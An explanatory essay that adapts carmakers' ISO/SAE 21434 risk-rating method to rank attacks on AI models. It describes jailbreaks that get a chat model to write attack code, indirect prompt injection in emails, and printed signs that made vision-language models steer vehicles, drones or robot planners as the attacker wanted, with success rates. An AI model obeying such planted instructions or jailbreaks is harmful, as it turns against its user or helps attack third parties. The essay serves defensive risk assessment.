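# Rating attackers: physical attacks on vehicle perception and remote jailbreaks of general-purpose AI

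## The two kinds of attack and the carmakers' rating method

Carmakers use threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) to judge how easily someone could attack a vehicle's electronics and how much harm would follow. The procedure comes from ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineers' association SAE International published in August 2021. Carmakers rate the risk of each threat as a whole number from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest), which helps them decide what to fix first.

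Companies that build general-purpose AI models have much the same problem. Attacks on their models differ enormously in difficulty and consequence, and somebody has to rank them. The carmakers' procedure is appealing because it has fixed steps and published example values that a second analyst can check. However, ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) covers the electrical and electronic systems of series-production road vehicles and excludes even the back-end servers behind them, so any particular step may not make sense for a chat model.

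### A stop sign and a chat model

A perception attack is a change to the physical scene, or to a sensor's input, that makes a vehicle misread its surroundings. The running example is a stop sign with a printed pattern stuck on its face. A human driver sees a stop sign with odd stickers, but the car's traffic sign recognition doesn't detect the sign. Traffic sign recognition is camera software that finds signs and shows them to the driver or, in more automated cars, acts on them.

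This kind of attack works on at least one car that people can buy. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three attack methods from the academic literature on four production cars of recent model years. The team had no access to the cars' software, so they computed each pattern against a publicly available recognition model, hoping that whatever fooled the model would also fool the car. Then they printed the pattern, stuck it on a sign and drove towards it at 5 mph across an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. On one car, two patterns each hid the stop sign in three runs out of three. The other 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign, method and public model never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the methods.

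Part of the gap may come from a design feature the team had not expected. In three of the four cars, the software stores a detected sign until the car has passed the sign's location, even if the sign has been out of view for a minute. A pattern meant to hide a sign therefore has to work at every moment of the approach when the camera might detect the sign. This makes the attack harder but doesn't always prevent it, since the car that lost the stop sign has the feature too. The team ran each combination only three times, at jogging pace, which is weak evidence about a real junction, though earlier studies had tried each attack only once.

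A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model so that it gives help its safeguards are meant to block. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm, such as training it to refuse, classifiers (separate programs that screen prompts and answers), monitoring and account bans. In the running example, a customer who wants to break into a company's network asks a chat model for working attack code. The model refuses the plain request, but writes the code when the customer sends the jailbreak. The jailbreak is rated on how hard it is to find and use, how widely it works, and what the customer can do afterwards, not on the wording of the prompt.

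In both cases someone gives a machine-learning system an input that its developer failed to prepare for. To fool a car, an attacker has to put a pattern on a road sign in person, and it affects only the cars that pass that sign. A jailbreak is text, which anyone can copy and try wherever the model is available. The person who types it is often a customer using the model, whereas someone who tampers with a sign is usually a stranger to the driver.

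### Why carmakers have to produce a rating

Use of the standard is voluntary, but *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), makes a vehicle-level risk assessment a condition of type approval, the official clearance of a vehicle model. An approval authority must refuse clearance if the manufacturer has not carried out an "exhaustive risk assessment" that covers the vehicle's individual elements, their interactions and their interactions with outside systems. The authority must also test a vehicle of the type, concentrating on the risks the assessment rated high. A low rating therefore tends to reduce both outside testing and engineering effort, so it matters how honestly the carmaker rated the risk.

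The regulation does not prescribe a rating method. It mentions ISO/SAE 21434 only in a footnote, as one example of what an authority's staff should know about. But the British approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, states in its guidance *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation's requirements map closely onto those of the standard.

An annex to the regulation lists threats that every manufacturer has to consider. These include debug ports left over from development, interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, for which the annex gives the example of a magnet that disturbs a sensor on the gearbox. A sticker on a road sign doesn't fit any of these entries well, because the attacker touches no part of the vehicle and the camera works correctly. It seems to fall under the manufacturer's further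 duty to consider "any other relevant risk".

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) records that the responsible UN working party adopted a clarification of the regulation's scope in September 2026, for a vote in March 2027. The regulation still concerns vehicles, and a company that sells access to a chat model has no duties under it.

### From asset to treatment

The analyst first defines the subject of the analysis. The standard calls this the item, meaning one or more components that together implement a function of the vehicle, such as braking. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, say its description needs the item's boundary, its functions, a preliminary architecture and any assumptions about security. For the stop sign, the item is the sign recognition system, including the camera. For the jailbreak, it would be the chat model and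 its safeguards.

The analysis proper starts with assets. An asset is anything that has value or contributes to it, and it has properties worth protecting, chiefly confidentiality, integrity and availability. The analyst then writes a damage scenario, which describes what would happen if one of these properties failed. In Abouelnaga and Jakobs's example, the asset is the messages that control a car's brakes, the property is integrity, and the damage scenario is a collision after the car brakes fully at high speed for no reason. For the stop sign, the asset is the recognition result and the damage scenario is a car that drives straight through a junction. For the chat model, the nearest thing to an asset is the model's decision to refuse, and the damage falls on the company whose network the customer attacks. The terms already fit poorly here, because ISO/SAE define a damage scenario as a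 consequence that involves a vehicle and affects a road user.

Carmakers next identify threat scenarios, the potential causes of the damage. A threat scenario specifies the property that fails, but not the attack technique. In *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, a guide for vehicle architects, Breier and Hou (2026) count the loss of a secret key's confidentiality as a threat scenario, but not the laboratory measurement that extracts the key. By that rule, "the car's recognition of a stop sign loses its integrity" is a threat scenario, and the printed pattern is one way to cause it. "The model's refusal of cyberattack requests fails" is another, and the jailbreak is one way to cause it.

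The analyst then rates the impact of each damage scenario as negligible, moderate, major or severe in each of four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. The safety levels derive from ISO 26262, the carmakers' standard for functional safety. The impact rating depends only on the consequence, so a sophisticated attack on the interior light rates no higher than a simple one with the same effect.

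After rating impact, analysts identify attack paths, the sequences of steps by which an attacker causes the harm. Some analysts start from the attacker's goal and split it into sub-goals, which gives an attack tree. Others start from known weaknesses and work upwards. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou et al., 2023) uses the old example of an attacker who wants an administrator's password. The attacker can guess it, which requires both a copy of the password file and a weak password, or look over the administrator's shoulder, which requires neither. For the stop sign, one path starts with computing a pattern, continues with printing it and fixing it to the sign, and ends when a car approaches. For the jailbreak, a path starts when the attacker finds or copies the prompt and ends when the customer uses what the model wrote.

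Each path gets a feasibility rating of very low, low, medium or high, based on how easy it would be to carry out successfully. Neither this rating nor the standard's definition of risk, which depends only on feasibility and impact, measures how many people will try. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the scenario usually takes the rating of the easiest one. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) presents a tool called DefenseWeaver, whose developers score each attack method separately and then combine the scores, because they consider direct judgements about a whole attack tree unreliable.

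The carmaker determines the risk value from impact and feasibility, then decides how to treat the risk. It can avoid the risk by removing the source, reduce it with a countermeasure, share it through a contract or insurance, or retain it. If it shares the risk, or retains it based on an assumption, it records its reasoning as a "cybersecurity claim" so that someone can reconsider the decision if the assumption fails.

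### Three ways to rate feasibility

Most of the difficulty is in the feasibility rating. The standard defines the four levels but doesn't prescribe how to assign them. Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe it as offering the "what" and not the "how". An annex gives three example approaches.

The simplest approach uses only the attack vector, which is how close the attacker has to get. A network attack rates high, an adjacent one medium, a local one low and a physical one very low. These terms come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to grade software flaws. In Google Cloud's definitions, a network attacker can be anywhere on the internet, while an adjacent attacker has to be on a logically neighbouring part of the network. A local attacker works by reading, writing or running things on the system, and a physical attacker has to touch or manipulate the vulnerable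 component. The stop sign attack is hard to classify this way because the attacker touches the sign and never the car.

The CVSS approach keeps the vector and adds three more facts about the attack. The analyst multiplies four numbers and a constant:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

E is the exploitability value, and every letter takes a larger number the easier the attack is. Bergler (2023) gives the ranges, and WhiteHat Security's *Understanding the CVSS Base Score* the levels behind them:

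- V is the attack vector, from 0.2 (physical) to 0.85 (network).
- C is attack complexity, from 0.44 (high) to 0.77 (low).
- P stands for the privileges the attacker needs beforehand, from 0.27 (high privileges) to 0.85 (none).
- U is user interaction: 0.62 if some other person has to do something for the attack to work, 0.85 if not.

A value of 2.96 to 3.89 means high feasibility, 2.00 to 2.95 medium, 1.06 to 1.99 low and 0.12 to 1.05 very low. The smallest and largest values the formula can produce are 0.12 and 3.89.

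The extra inputs make less difference than one might expect. Breier and Hou worked out the highest value possible for each vector, which the table shows beside the vector-only rating.

| Attack vector | Rating by vector alone | Highest possible E | Best rating by CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | High | 3.89 | High |
| Adjacent | Medium | 2.84 | Medium |
| Local | Low | 2.52 | Medium |
| Physical | Very low | 0.91 | Very low |

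Only a network attack can rate high. A physical attack rates very low, however little skill it takes and whatever the values of the other three factors.

The attack-potential approach measures effort instead of distance. It derives from ISO/IEC 18045, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The analyst scores five factors and adds up the scores. Elapsed time is the time needed to find the weakness and to develop and apply the attack. Specialist expertise is the skill the attacker needs. Knowledge of the item is how closely guarded the necessary information is. Window of opportunity is how much access the attacker gets to the target, and for how long. Equipment ranges from ordinary tools to several custom-built ones.

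| Factor | Levels and scores |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day: 0; up to 1 week: 1; up to 1 month: 4; up to 6 months: 17; more than 6 months: 19 |
| Specialist expertise | layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
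| Equipment | standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |

| Sum of the five scores | Attack feasibility |
|---|---|
| 0–13 | High |
| 14–19 | Medium |
| 20–24 | Low |
| 25 or more | Very low |

A high sum means that an attack takes more effort and is therefore less feasible, which confuses newcomers. The scale is also uneven. The score for elapsed time jumps from 4 at one month to 17 at six months, and elapsed time is the only factor that can move an attack out of the "high" feasibility band by itself, since no other factor scores above 11. The scores also depend on judgement. Breier and Hou cite industry practitioners who found that analysts interpret the window of opportunity in very different ways.

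In *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting write as assessors who check companies' work against the standard. They expect the three approaches to hardly ever produce the same ratings, although a company can use any of them and still comply with the standard. How much the results can differ depends on the last table, which turns feasibility and impact into risk.

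### The risk matrix and one case by hand

The standard's example matrix, which Unger and colleagues reproduce, contains these risk values:

| Attack feasibility | Negligible impact | Moderate impact | Major impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| High | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In Breier and Hou's experience, companies commonly start to reduce risks at a value of 3. A moderate harm reaches 3 only if the attack is easy, while a severe harm reaches it even at low feasibility. An attack path with "very low" feasibility stays at 2 or below even if it could kill people, so a careless "very low" rating can leave a serious risk unreduced.

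A debug port is a good first example because rating it takes little arithmetic. Engineers use debug ports during development, manufacturing and repair to read a control unit's memory and control what it runs. Sometimes a port stays open in cars sold to customers. Breier and Hou rate an open port on a representative gateway, the control unit that routes messages between the car's internal networks and its outside connection. The gateway's software contains a secret key that unlocks privileged diagnostic functions and is the same in every car of that type.

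The asset is the key, and the threat scenario is the loss of its confidentiality. Breier and Hou assume a major impact. The attacker buys a gateway of the same type on the parts market, connects a debug probe and reads out the memory. This takes less than a day (0 points) and requires a proficient attacker (3). The necessary knowledge is public (0), the attacker owns the unit and can take as long as they like (0), and a debug probe counts as standard equipment (0). The sum is 3, so feasibility is high, which together with the major impact gives a risk value of 4. If the attacker had to get at a stranger's car unnoticed, the window of opportunity would score 10 instead of 0 and the sum would rise to 13, which still just counts as high feasibility.

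The other two approaches both give the same port a very low feasibility rating and a risk value of 1. Under the attack vector approach, the rating is very low because the attack is physical. Under the CVSS approach, the score is only 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.91, which is also very low, even if the analyst makes every other assumption in the attacker's favour (low complexity, no privileges needed, no help needed from anyone else).

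The 4 is surely the better answer. One easy read-out exposes a secret that works across the whole fleet, and a method that rates this the same as extracting a key from a hardened chip misses the information that matters. Rating by vector alone would make the opposite error for an online chat model, because every attack over the internet would be rated high, even if it took months to find.

To treat the risk, Breier and Hou first lock the port and check the lock on a production sample. An attacker could still extract the key in harder ways. They then replace the shared key with certificates, so the gateway holds only a public key and no secret that an attacker could steal.

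All these numbers are examples. The feasibility values and the risk matrix are in informative annexes, which in ISO usage are guidance and not requirements, so companies may use their own. That choice can change an attack's rating. The standard's example scale gives an attack of up to six months 17 points for time, while the scale from EVITA, a research project on in-vehicle network security that Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe, gives it 10. An attack that takes a proficient person four months and scores zero on every other factor totals 20 on the standard's example scale, which is low feasibility. With EVITA's 10 points for time it totals 13, which falls in the standard's band for high feasibility.

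Some companies use HEAVENS, a method that leaves out elapsed time. Röttgermann and colleagues compared it with the attack-potential approach across all 256 combinations of the remaining four factors. The two methods gave the same rating in 189 combinations and never differed by more than one level. Some of this agreement comes from how the comparison was made, because the missing time score was filled in as half the sum of the other four. A company that uses its own scale needs a reason for it. Röttgermann and colleagues warn that arguing that the standard's approaches are only recommendations is a weak defence in an assessment, because those approaches count as the state of the technology.

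## Step one: say who the attacker is, including when it is the user

The debug port that Breier and Hou rated is easier to attack for someone who has bought the gateway than for someone who has to work unnoticed on a stranger's car. An analyst therefore has to decide who the attacker is before scoring anything, and should write that decision down so that a second analyst can disagree with it.

The result is an attacker model, a statement of who the attacker is, what access and resources they have, and what they want. Most systems face several kinds of attacker, so it helps to write a profile for each with the same six entries.

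### What goes into a profile

Position is the attacker's relation to the system and to the people who depend on it, such as stranger or customer. Access is what the attacker can touch, read or send, for how long, and whether they can see the result of each attempt. Resources are money, time, skill and equipment. The aim is the outcome the attacker wants, stated specifically enough to tell whether they got it. The last two entries are what the attacker would gain by succeeding and what they would lose if caught.

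The feasibility rating uses only two of these six entries, access and resources, but the analyst still needs the gain and the penalty to judge which controls could work. A fine may deter a car owner who wants to save money but not somebody who wants to hurt a stranger. *Beyond the Dolev-Yao Model* (2016), a study of attackers on connected vehicles, describes the owner as a rational attacker who probably won't attempt a hack that costs more than it is worth. The Dolev-Yao model is a standard assumption in research on security protocols that the attacker can read and alter every message on the network. It is a cautious assumption for designing a protocol, but it doesn't help an analyst work out who would attack a particular car or why.

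Numbers make an attacker profile much easier to argue about. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI developer that worries about "novices", who have little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000. A misuse attempt only counts if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. A reader who thinks $30,000 is too low can say so, whereas nobody can check a rating that assumes "a motivated individual". The definition also affects how the developer tests its safeguards, because its testers have to be more competent on average than the novices they stand in for.

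The table gives starting profiles for five attackers. An analyst would replace the general entries with specific ones for the system at hand.

| | Stranger at the roadside | Vehicle owner | Account holder | Third party who plants instructions | Holder of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Outsider to the car and its driver | Customer of the carmaker | Customer of the AI developer | Outsider to both the developer and the user | Runs a private copy of the model |
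| Access | The road scene, until somebody notices; never the car itself | The whole car, without time limit | Prompts and answers, through an account that the developer can watch and close | Any text or place the model will read; often no view of the user's request or the model's answer | All the model's parameters, with unlimited private attempts |
| Resources | A printer, a public recognition model, some skill in machine learning | Usually little technical knowledge, but money for a device or a tuner | Anything from a copied prompt to a professional team | Ability to write a convincing text; perhaps another model to practise on | Hardware to run the model; skill to alter it, or a copy that someone else altered |
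| Aim | Make cars misread the scene | Use or sell the car on terms that the maker or the law forbids | Get help that the safeguards block | Make the model act against its user | Get help without any safeguards |
| What success brings | Disruption or injury, rarely money | A higher resale price, or a feature without paying for it | Output to use elsewhere, such as attack code | The user's data or money, or control of a machine | The same output as the account holder, as often as wanted |
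| What being caught costs | Prosecution | Loss of the feature or the warranty, a fine, in some places prison | Loss of the account, perhaps a report to the police | Removal of the text; prosecution if anyone can trace it | Little from the developer; prosecution for whatever harm follows |

The column for owners follows *A Formal Model to Facilitate Security Testing in Modern Automotive Systems* (2018), in which drivers have unlimited access but usually don't know how the car works inside. The paper counts anyone with permission to drive as a driver, including valets and car-sharing members, so an analyst may want to separate them from the legal owner.

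People can move between the columns. Someone may develop an attack privately on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and then try it on a commercial model through an ordinary account. Wang and colleagues prepared their sign patterns in much the same way.

### Whose side the user is on

In the stop sign attack, the driver, the carmaker and the other people at the junction all want the car to recognize the sign. Only the attacker wants the system to fail, and the victim is the system's user, the driver.

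In the jailbreak, the user is the attacker. The customer gets the attack code they asked for from a chat model, and it is useful to them only if the model wrote it well. The model's ability to program works as intended, but the restriction on using it fails. The people harmed are at the company whose network the customer breaks into, and they have no part in the conversation and no contract with the developer.

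When the attacker is the user, the developer can't rely on complaints to reveal the problem, so it has to monitor its own customers. A driver whose car ignores a stop sign has every reason to complain and accept a repair. A customer with a working jailbreak keeps quiet about it, and the company attacked with the resulting code may never learn that a model was involved. The developer also can't rely on the user to step in. A driver who sees the junction can brake, but the only person watching the chat model's answers is the one who wants the attack code.

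Improving the system also has opposite effects in the two cases. Better recognition software generally makes a car harder to fool, and it helps the driver whether or not there is an attacker. A model that is better at programming is more useful to honest customers, but each successful jailbreak also does more damage.

"The system fails" needs care because a successful perception attack may not look like a malfunction. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) mounted a screen on the back of an attacker's car and drove it in front of a self-driving car. Patterns on the screen nudged the following car off its planned route, and the attacker's software used footage from a rear-facing camera to choose each new pattern based on how the car reacted. In a driving simulator, the following car ended up at the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. It obeyed the traffic rules and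 drove smoothly throughout, so a bystander would have seen nothing wrong, even though it had failed to take its passenger to the right place.

The useful question is whose purpose the system serves after a successful attack. If it no longer serves the user's purpose, the user may help defend against the attack, and the carmakers' assumptions mostly hold. If it still serves the user, it may be harming someone else, in which case the user's cooperation is useless as a control.

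### Owners who attack their own cars

Breier and Hou list five profiles for attacks on a vehicle's hardware: the owner; a workshop with authorised access for hours or days; an unauthorised third party with minutes to hours of access to someone else's car; an analyst who buys an identical unit on the parts market; and a remote attacker who already runs software on the vehicle. They argue that the owner is easily overlooked because ISO/SAE 21434 rates harm to road users, so people who tamper with their own cars seem to be out of scope. They are in scope when the damage reaches others, as it does with a defeated speed limiter, tampered emission controls, a false odometer reading or a disabled safety monitor. The standard also allows a company to add impact categories for harm to its own assets.

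Leaving the owner out can greatly change the result. In one of Breier and Hou's worked cases, an owner wants to remove a speed limit stored in the engine control unit. A password protects the unit's memory, but a well-timed electromagnetic pulse can make the unit skip the password check. For an owner who repeats a published attack of this kind, the attack-potential scores add up to 11, so feasibility is high. Breier and Hou assume a major impact, which gives a risk value of 4. With a workshop's access and the other scores unchanged, the sum is 15, feasibility is medium and the risk value is 3. For a stranger, the sum would be 21, feasibility would be low and the risk value would be 2, which is below the level at which companies commonly act. Strangers have little reason to attack the limiter, but an analyst who considered only them would leave it as it is.

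*Automotive Cybersecurity* (2019) lists "vehicle enhancement" by owners as an attacker's goal alongside theft and extortion, with lower mileage, engine tuning and unofficial software as examples. Odometer fraud is the oldest and best documented of these problems. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, determined in 2002 that sellers passed on more than 450,000 vehicles a year with false readings, which cost buyers more than $1 billion annually. That estimate is old but still cited. Turpen (2025), in *Odometer Fraud Is Getting More Commonplace, Thanks to Electronics*, gives a more recent figure from the vehicle history company Carfax of 2.14 million vehicles on the road with false odometers. This figure counts cars in use rather than yearly sales, so the two can't show a trend.

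The owner who commits this fraud is often a business. Reynolds (2026) reports in *Irving Police Find 75+ Vehicles With 6.2 Million Miles Rolled Back* that police in Irving, Texas, found more than 75 such cars at a single dealership, with an average of roughly 80,000 miles missing per car. The cars drive normally, and the victim is whoever buys one.

Paid or restricted features are a newer target. In April 2026, Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access* described devices, costing about €500, that plug into a Tesla's internal network and switch on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance feature, in countries that haven't approved it. Tesla looked for abnormal behaviour in its cars' logs, then remotely removed the feature from cars in Europe, South Korea, China and Turkey. In China it permanently banned owners from using the feature, including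 some who had paid for it. It also warned owners that it might refuse warranty repairs and that they would be fully liable for any accident.

Other owners fit devices that suppress the prompts a car uses to check that the driver is paying attention. Electrek considers this arguably more dangerous than unlocking the feature abroad. That seems right, because it removes a safety check that protects other people on the road. The US regulator has shut down some of these products.

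South Korea treats the tampering itself as the offence, even if no crash follows. DigitalToday reported in March 2026 that the transport ministry counts unauthorised activation as altering software that could affect safe operation, and that the car becomes illegal to drive because it no longer meets safety standards. The maximum penalty is two years in prison or a fine of 20 million won, about $13,600.

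The money involved shows why the last two entries in the profile matter. Only Teslas built in the United States can legally use the feature in South Korea. An engineering professor told The Investor that these cost about 20 million won more than the Chinese-built versions, and that the feature costs another 8 to 9 million. An owner who gets the feature with a €500 device therefore saves more than the largest possible fine. Tesla's ability to take the feature away probably matters more than the fine, because it removes the gain.

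The effect of enforcement is less certain. The Asia Business Daily's *Tesla's Unauthorized Full Self-Driving Activation Prompts Investigation Request from Ministry of Land* reported that attempts fell sharply in April 2026 after Tesla began deactivating cars remotely. The Investor counted 85 recorded attempts by April 28 and quoted industry officials who thought the measures had limited effect. Privacy law restricts the authorities' access to data from individual cars, so recorded attempts could also have fallen because owners got better at hiding them.

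Jailbreaks are much more like owners' attacks on their own vehicles than like stickers on stop signs. The attacker is a paying customer who keeps using the system while breaking the maker's rules. The customer often needs no skill, because somebody else does the difficult part and sells or publishes the result. The maker can monitor use remotely and withdraw the service, and the people who may get hurt had no say. A developer that wants to know how customers respond to bans, monitoring and the threat of prosecution will probably learn more from odometer tampering and unlocked features than from stickers on road signs.

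Owner attacks on cars and user jailbreaks differ in scale. *Beyond the Dolev-Yao Model* notes that owner attacks usually affect only one vehicle, and each of the Tesla owners had to buy a device and plug it in. A jailbreak needs no hardware, and thousands of people can use the same text. A car is also registered to a known keeper, who shares the road with everyone the tampering endangers. A chat account may be tied to little more than an email address, and its holder can be on a different continent from the victim.

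### When the AI attacker is a stranger after all

Some attacks on AI models resemble the roadside case. Planted instructions, also called indirect prompt injection, are text that someone puts where a model will read it, so that the model acts against its user. Suppose a customer asks an AI agent, a model that can take actions such as sending email, to summarise messages from a supplier. One message contains an instruction to forward the customer's files to an outside address. If the agent obeys, it has failed the customer. The attacker doesn't need an account with the developer.

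The text can also be on a physical sign. Vision-language models take in images as well as text, and some researchers now use them to drive small vehicles or plan a robot's movements. A conventional recognition system detects or ignores writing in a scene, whereas a vision-language model may follow it as an instruction.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this with printed signs. Their attacker can show the vehicle a sign but can't touch it or break into its software. However, the attacker can query the model beforehand and knows the vehicle's task and standing instructions. A passer-by wouldn't know that much, though the team argues that such details often leak or appear in product documentation.

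Because the attacker doesn't know exactly which picture the camera will take, the team searched for signs that worked across many photographs of a scene. They optimised the wording together with visual features such as colour, size and position. For the physical test, they put a second robot in front of a small robotic vehicle, so that the correct command was to stop, and printed a sign telling the vehicle to proceed. The table shows how often the model ordered the vehicle to proceed in photographs taken by its camera in varying light and from varying positions.

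| Model | No sign | Sign on the robot in front | Sign beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

GPT-4o did better than InternVL without a sign but much worse with one. Burbano and colleagues suspect this is because it reads text better. In one case, it wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, but treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe and gave the order. Better vision alone wouldn't have helped, because the model had already identified the danger.

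The wording of the sign mattered more than its look. In a drone-landing task with GPT-4o, signs with poorly chosen words succeeded 6% of the time, even with an optimised appearance. Well-chosen words succeeded 26% of the time on a plain sign and 73% with an optimised appearance. In a simulated flight with two roofs, one clear and one covered in debris, the drone had always landed on the clear roof. Once the debris-covered roof carried a sign, the drone chose that roof in 92% of runs.

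These rates are far above the 6.67% that Wang and colleagues measured on production cars, but those cars used dedicated sign recognition, while the CHAI vehicle took its commands from a general-purpose model with no special training for driving. The results are evidence about what might happen if carmakers let such models make driving decisions, but they are little evidence about cars already on the road.

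*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) used simpler signs and found lower rates. Each model received a command, such as to put a fruit in the blue basket, and an overhead photograph of a table with fruit, vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note. The team wrote 20 hostile notes and a harmless one that wished the reader a nice day. They tested each note with three table layouts, three commands and three models, and ran every combination ten times, for a total of 5,670 trials. An attack counted as a success only if the model chose what the note's author wanted, not if it made some other mistake.

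The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes that claimed authority or forbade the correct basket worked on all three. The models' written reasoning almost always mentioned the note when an attack succeeded, but often mentioned it when the attack failed too. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that a model's resistance depends on whether it attends to text in the scene and whether it follows that text. The team scored only the models' plans, without moving a robot arm, and all three models are well behind the current ones.

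They also tried three defences: telling the model to ignore any written instructions in the picture, using a separate call to the same model to check the plan, and masking the text before giving the picture to the model. All three cut the success rate substantially, but they may also get in the way of the many useful robots that have to read labels to do their job.

A stranger who plants instructions typically has much less information than an account holder. In *Devil in the Lens* (2026), which covers cameras that people wear, the attacker knows what kind of place the user is in but not what the user will ask, so the text has to work for all the likely questions. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), the attacker has no access to the model, and so picks the text in advance and then searches for a good place to put it. An account holder, by contrast,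 sees every answer and can adjust the next prompt. An analyst who leaves this large advantage out of the access entry will make the two attackers look more alike than they are.

With planted instructions, the user is again on the developer's side, and banning their account would punish the victim. People who rely on an agent to handle their email will usually accept a confirmation step before it sends files to a stranger, and they'll report problems.

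### When the customer is also the suspect

Making sign recognition more robust has almost no downside for honest drivers, because nobody needs a car that misses stop signs, but blocking requests for attack code hinders honest customers considerably. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. A tester may send a chat model exactly the same request as a criminal, so the developer can't tell them apart by reading the request more carefully.

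In a 2026 post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It prohibits the most dangerous, such as writing ransomware, for everyone. The second category, "high-risk dual use", includes penetration testing and writing programs that exploit a software flaw. Anthropic says legitimate and harmful work in this category differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". It expects to block these requests until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy. The other two categories are low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign work, such as fixing known flaws.

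The classifiers that enforce these categories make mistakes, so Anthropic adds a "safety margin" by blocking any request that doesn't look very clearly safe, including some harmless ones. A wider margin catches more attacks but also turns away more honest users, and Anthropic made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests, even though it doesn't consider them highly concerning.

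Cars present a milder version of the same difficulty, since harmless and harmful uses of location tracking send the server the same request. *Beyond the Dolev-Yao Model* points out that an owner can use the function to find a parked car or keep a driver's logbook, but also to spy on a spouse or child who borrows the car.

When a request doesn't show whether the user is an attacker, the developer needs information about the user. One option is vetted access, where the developer checks certain customers and relaxes safeguards for those who pass. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes this approach for safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Staff manually check whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it complies with Anthropic's policies and how well it protects its own systems. Customers who pass can use models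 without the classifiers that normally screen answers in real time. Carmakers do something similar when they give authorised workshops access to privileged diagnostic functions.

Vetting reduces the burden on honest experts, at least those who work for an organisation that a reviewer can check. Independent researchers may find it harder to qualify. Vetting also creates a new kind of attacker, who abuses or steals an exemption. Anthropic lists this as a threat and pays outside firms to watch for markets in leaked access keys, especially those from exempt organisations. The profile of an account holder therefore needs at least two versions, one for ordinary customers and one for vetted ones.

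A ban is a weak penalty if the customer can open another account in a few minutes. Clymer and colleagues therefore have their hypothetical developer verify customers' identities, so a banned user has difficulty returning and risks attracting suspicion by trying. The developer responds to repeated suspicious requests with a temporary suspension, then a warning and a ban. If the incidents are serious enough, a person reviews them and reports the user to the authorities.

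They also propose a way to measure how much bans slow an attacker. The developer's testers keep their accounts while they try to get past the safeguards, but they are notified each time they would have been banned. A separate team works out how long it takes to get around the identity check, using expert judgement for methods that would be illegal to try. The developer then adds that time to the attack for every ban. If a new identity took two days to arrange and a tester would have lost five accounts, the bans would add ten days. That is a serious obstacle for a novice who gives up after two or three weeks, but a well-funded group could arrange several identities in parallel.

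Identity checks change the last entry in the profile, because an attacker who has given a real name has more to lose than an email address. They don't reveal what someone intends, though. A verified customer can still be a criminal, and someone else may have taken over the account.

### One profile for everyone

The usual error is to write a single attacker profile and apply it to every attack path. This can go unnoticed for a long time because each rating looks reasonable by itself. One symptom is an access score that is the same for every path. Another is credit for controls that can't affect the attacker. For example, assessors may rate planted instructions as unlikely to succeed because the developer bans abusive accounts, even though the attacker has no account to lose. They may also count identity checks as protection for an open-weight model, even though its holders never have to identify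 themselves and the developer can't update their copies.

A single attacker profile also tends to be too strong or too weak. Nearly every attack looks feasible if the analyst imagines a government agency with unlimited money, so the ratings no longer help anyone decide what to fix first, and nearly everything looks safe if the analyst imagines a bored teenager. Clymer and colleagues restrict their argument to novices, but they state as a separate claim that the AI assistant creates no risk of the kind in question except by helping novices along one particular route. The developer then has to defend that claim, and a critic who thinks experts matter more can dispute it directly.

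Anthropic's 2025 report considers several kinds of attacker. Anthropic is most concerned about someone who uses a publicly available universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets detailed and accurate answers to most questions within a domain. The report also covers people who develop such a jailbreak themselves, obtain an unpublished one, exploit a trusted customer's exemption, or steal the model's parameters. Anthropic considers these other routes unlikely given its safeguards. It says its protection is weaker against attackers who need only a little help from the model. These judgements are open to doubt, but each is at least about a specific kind of attacker.

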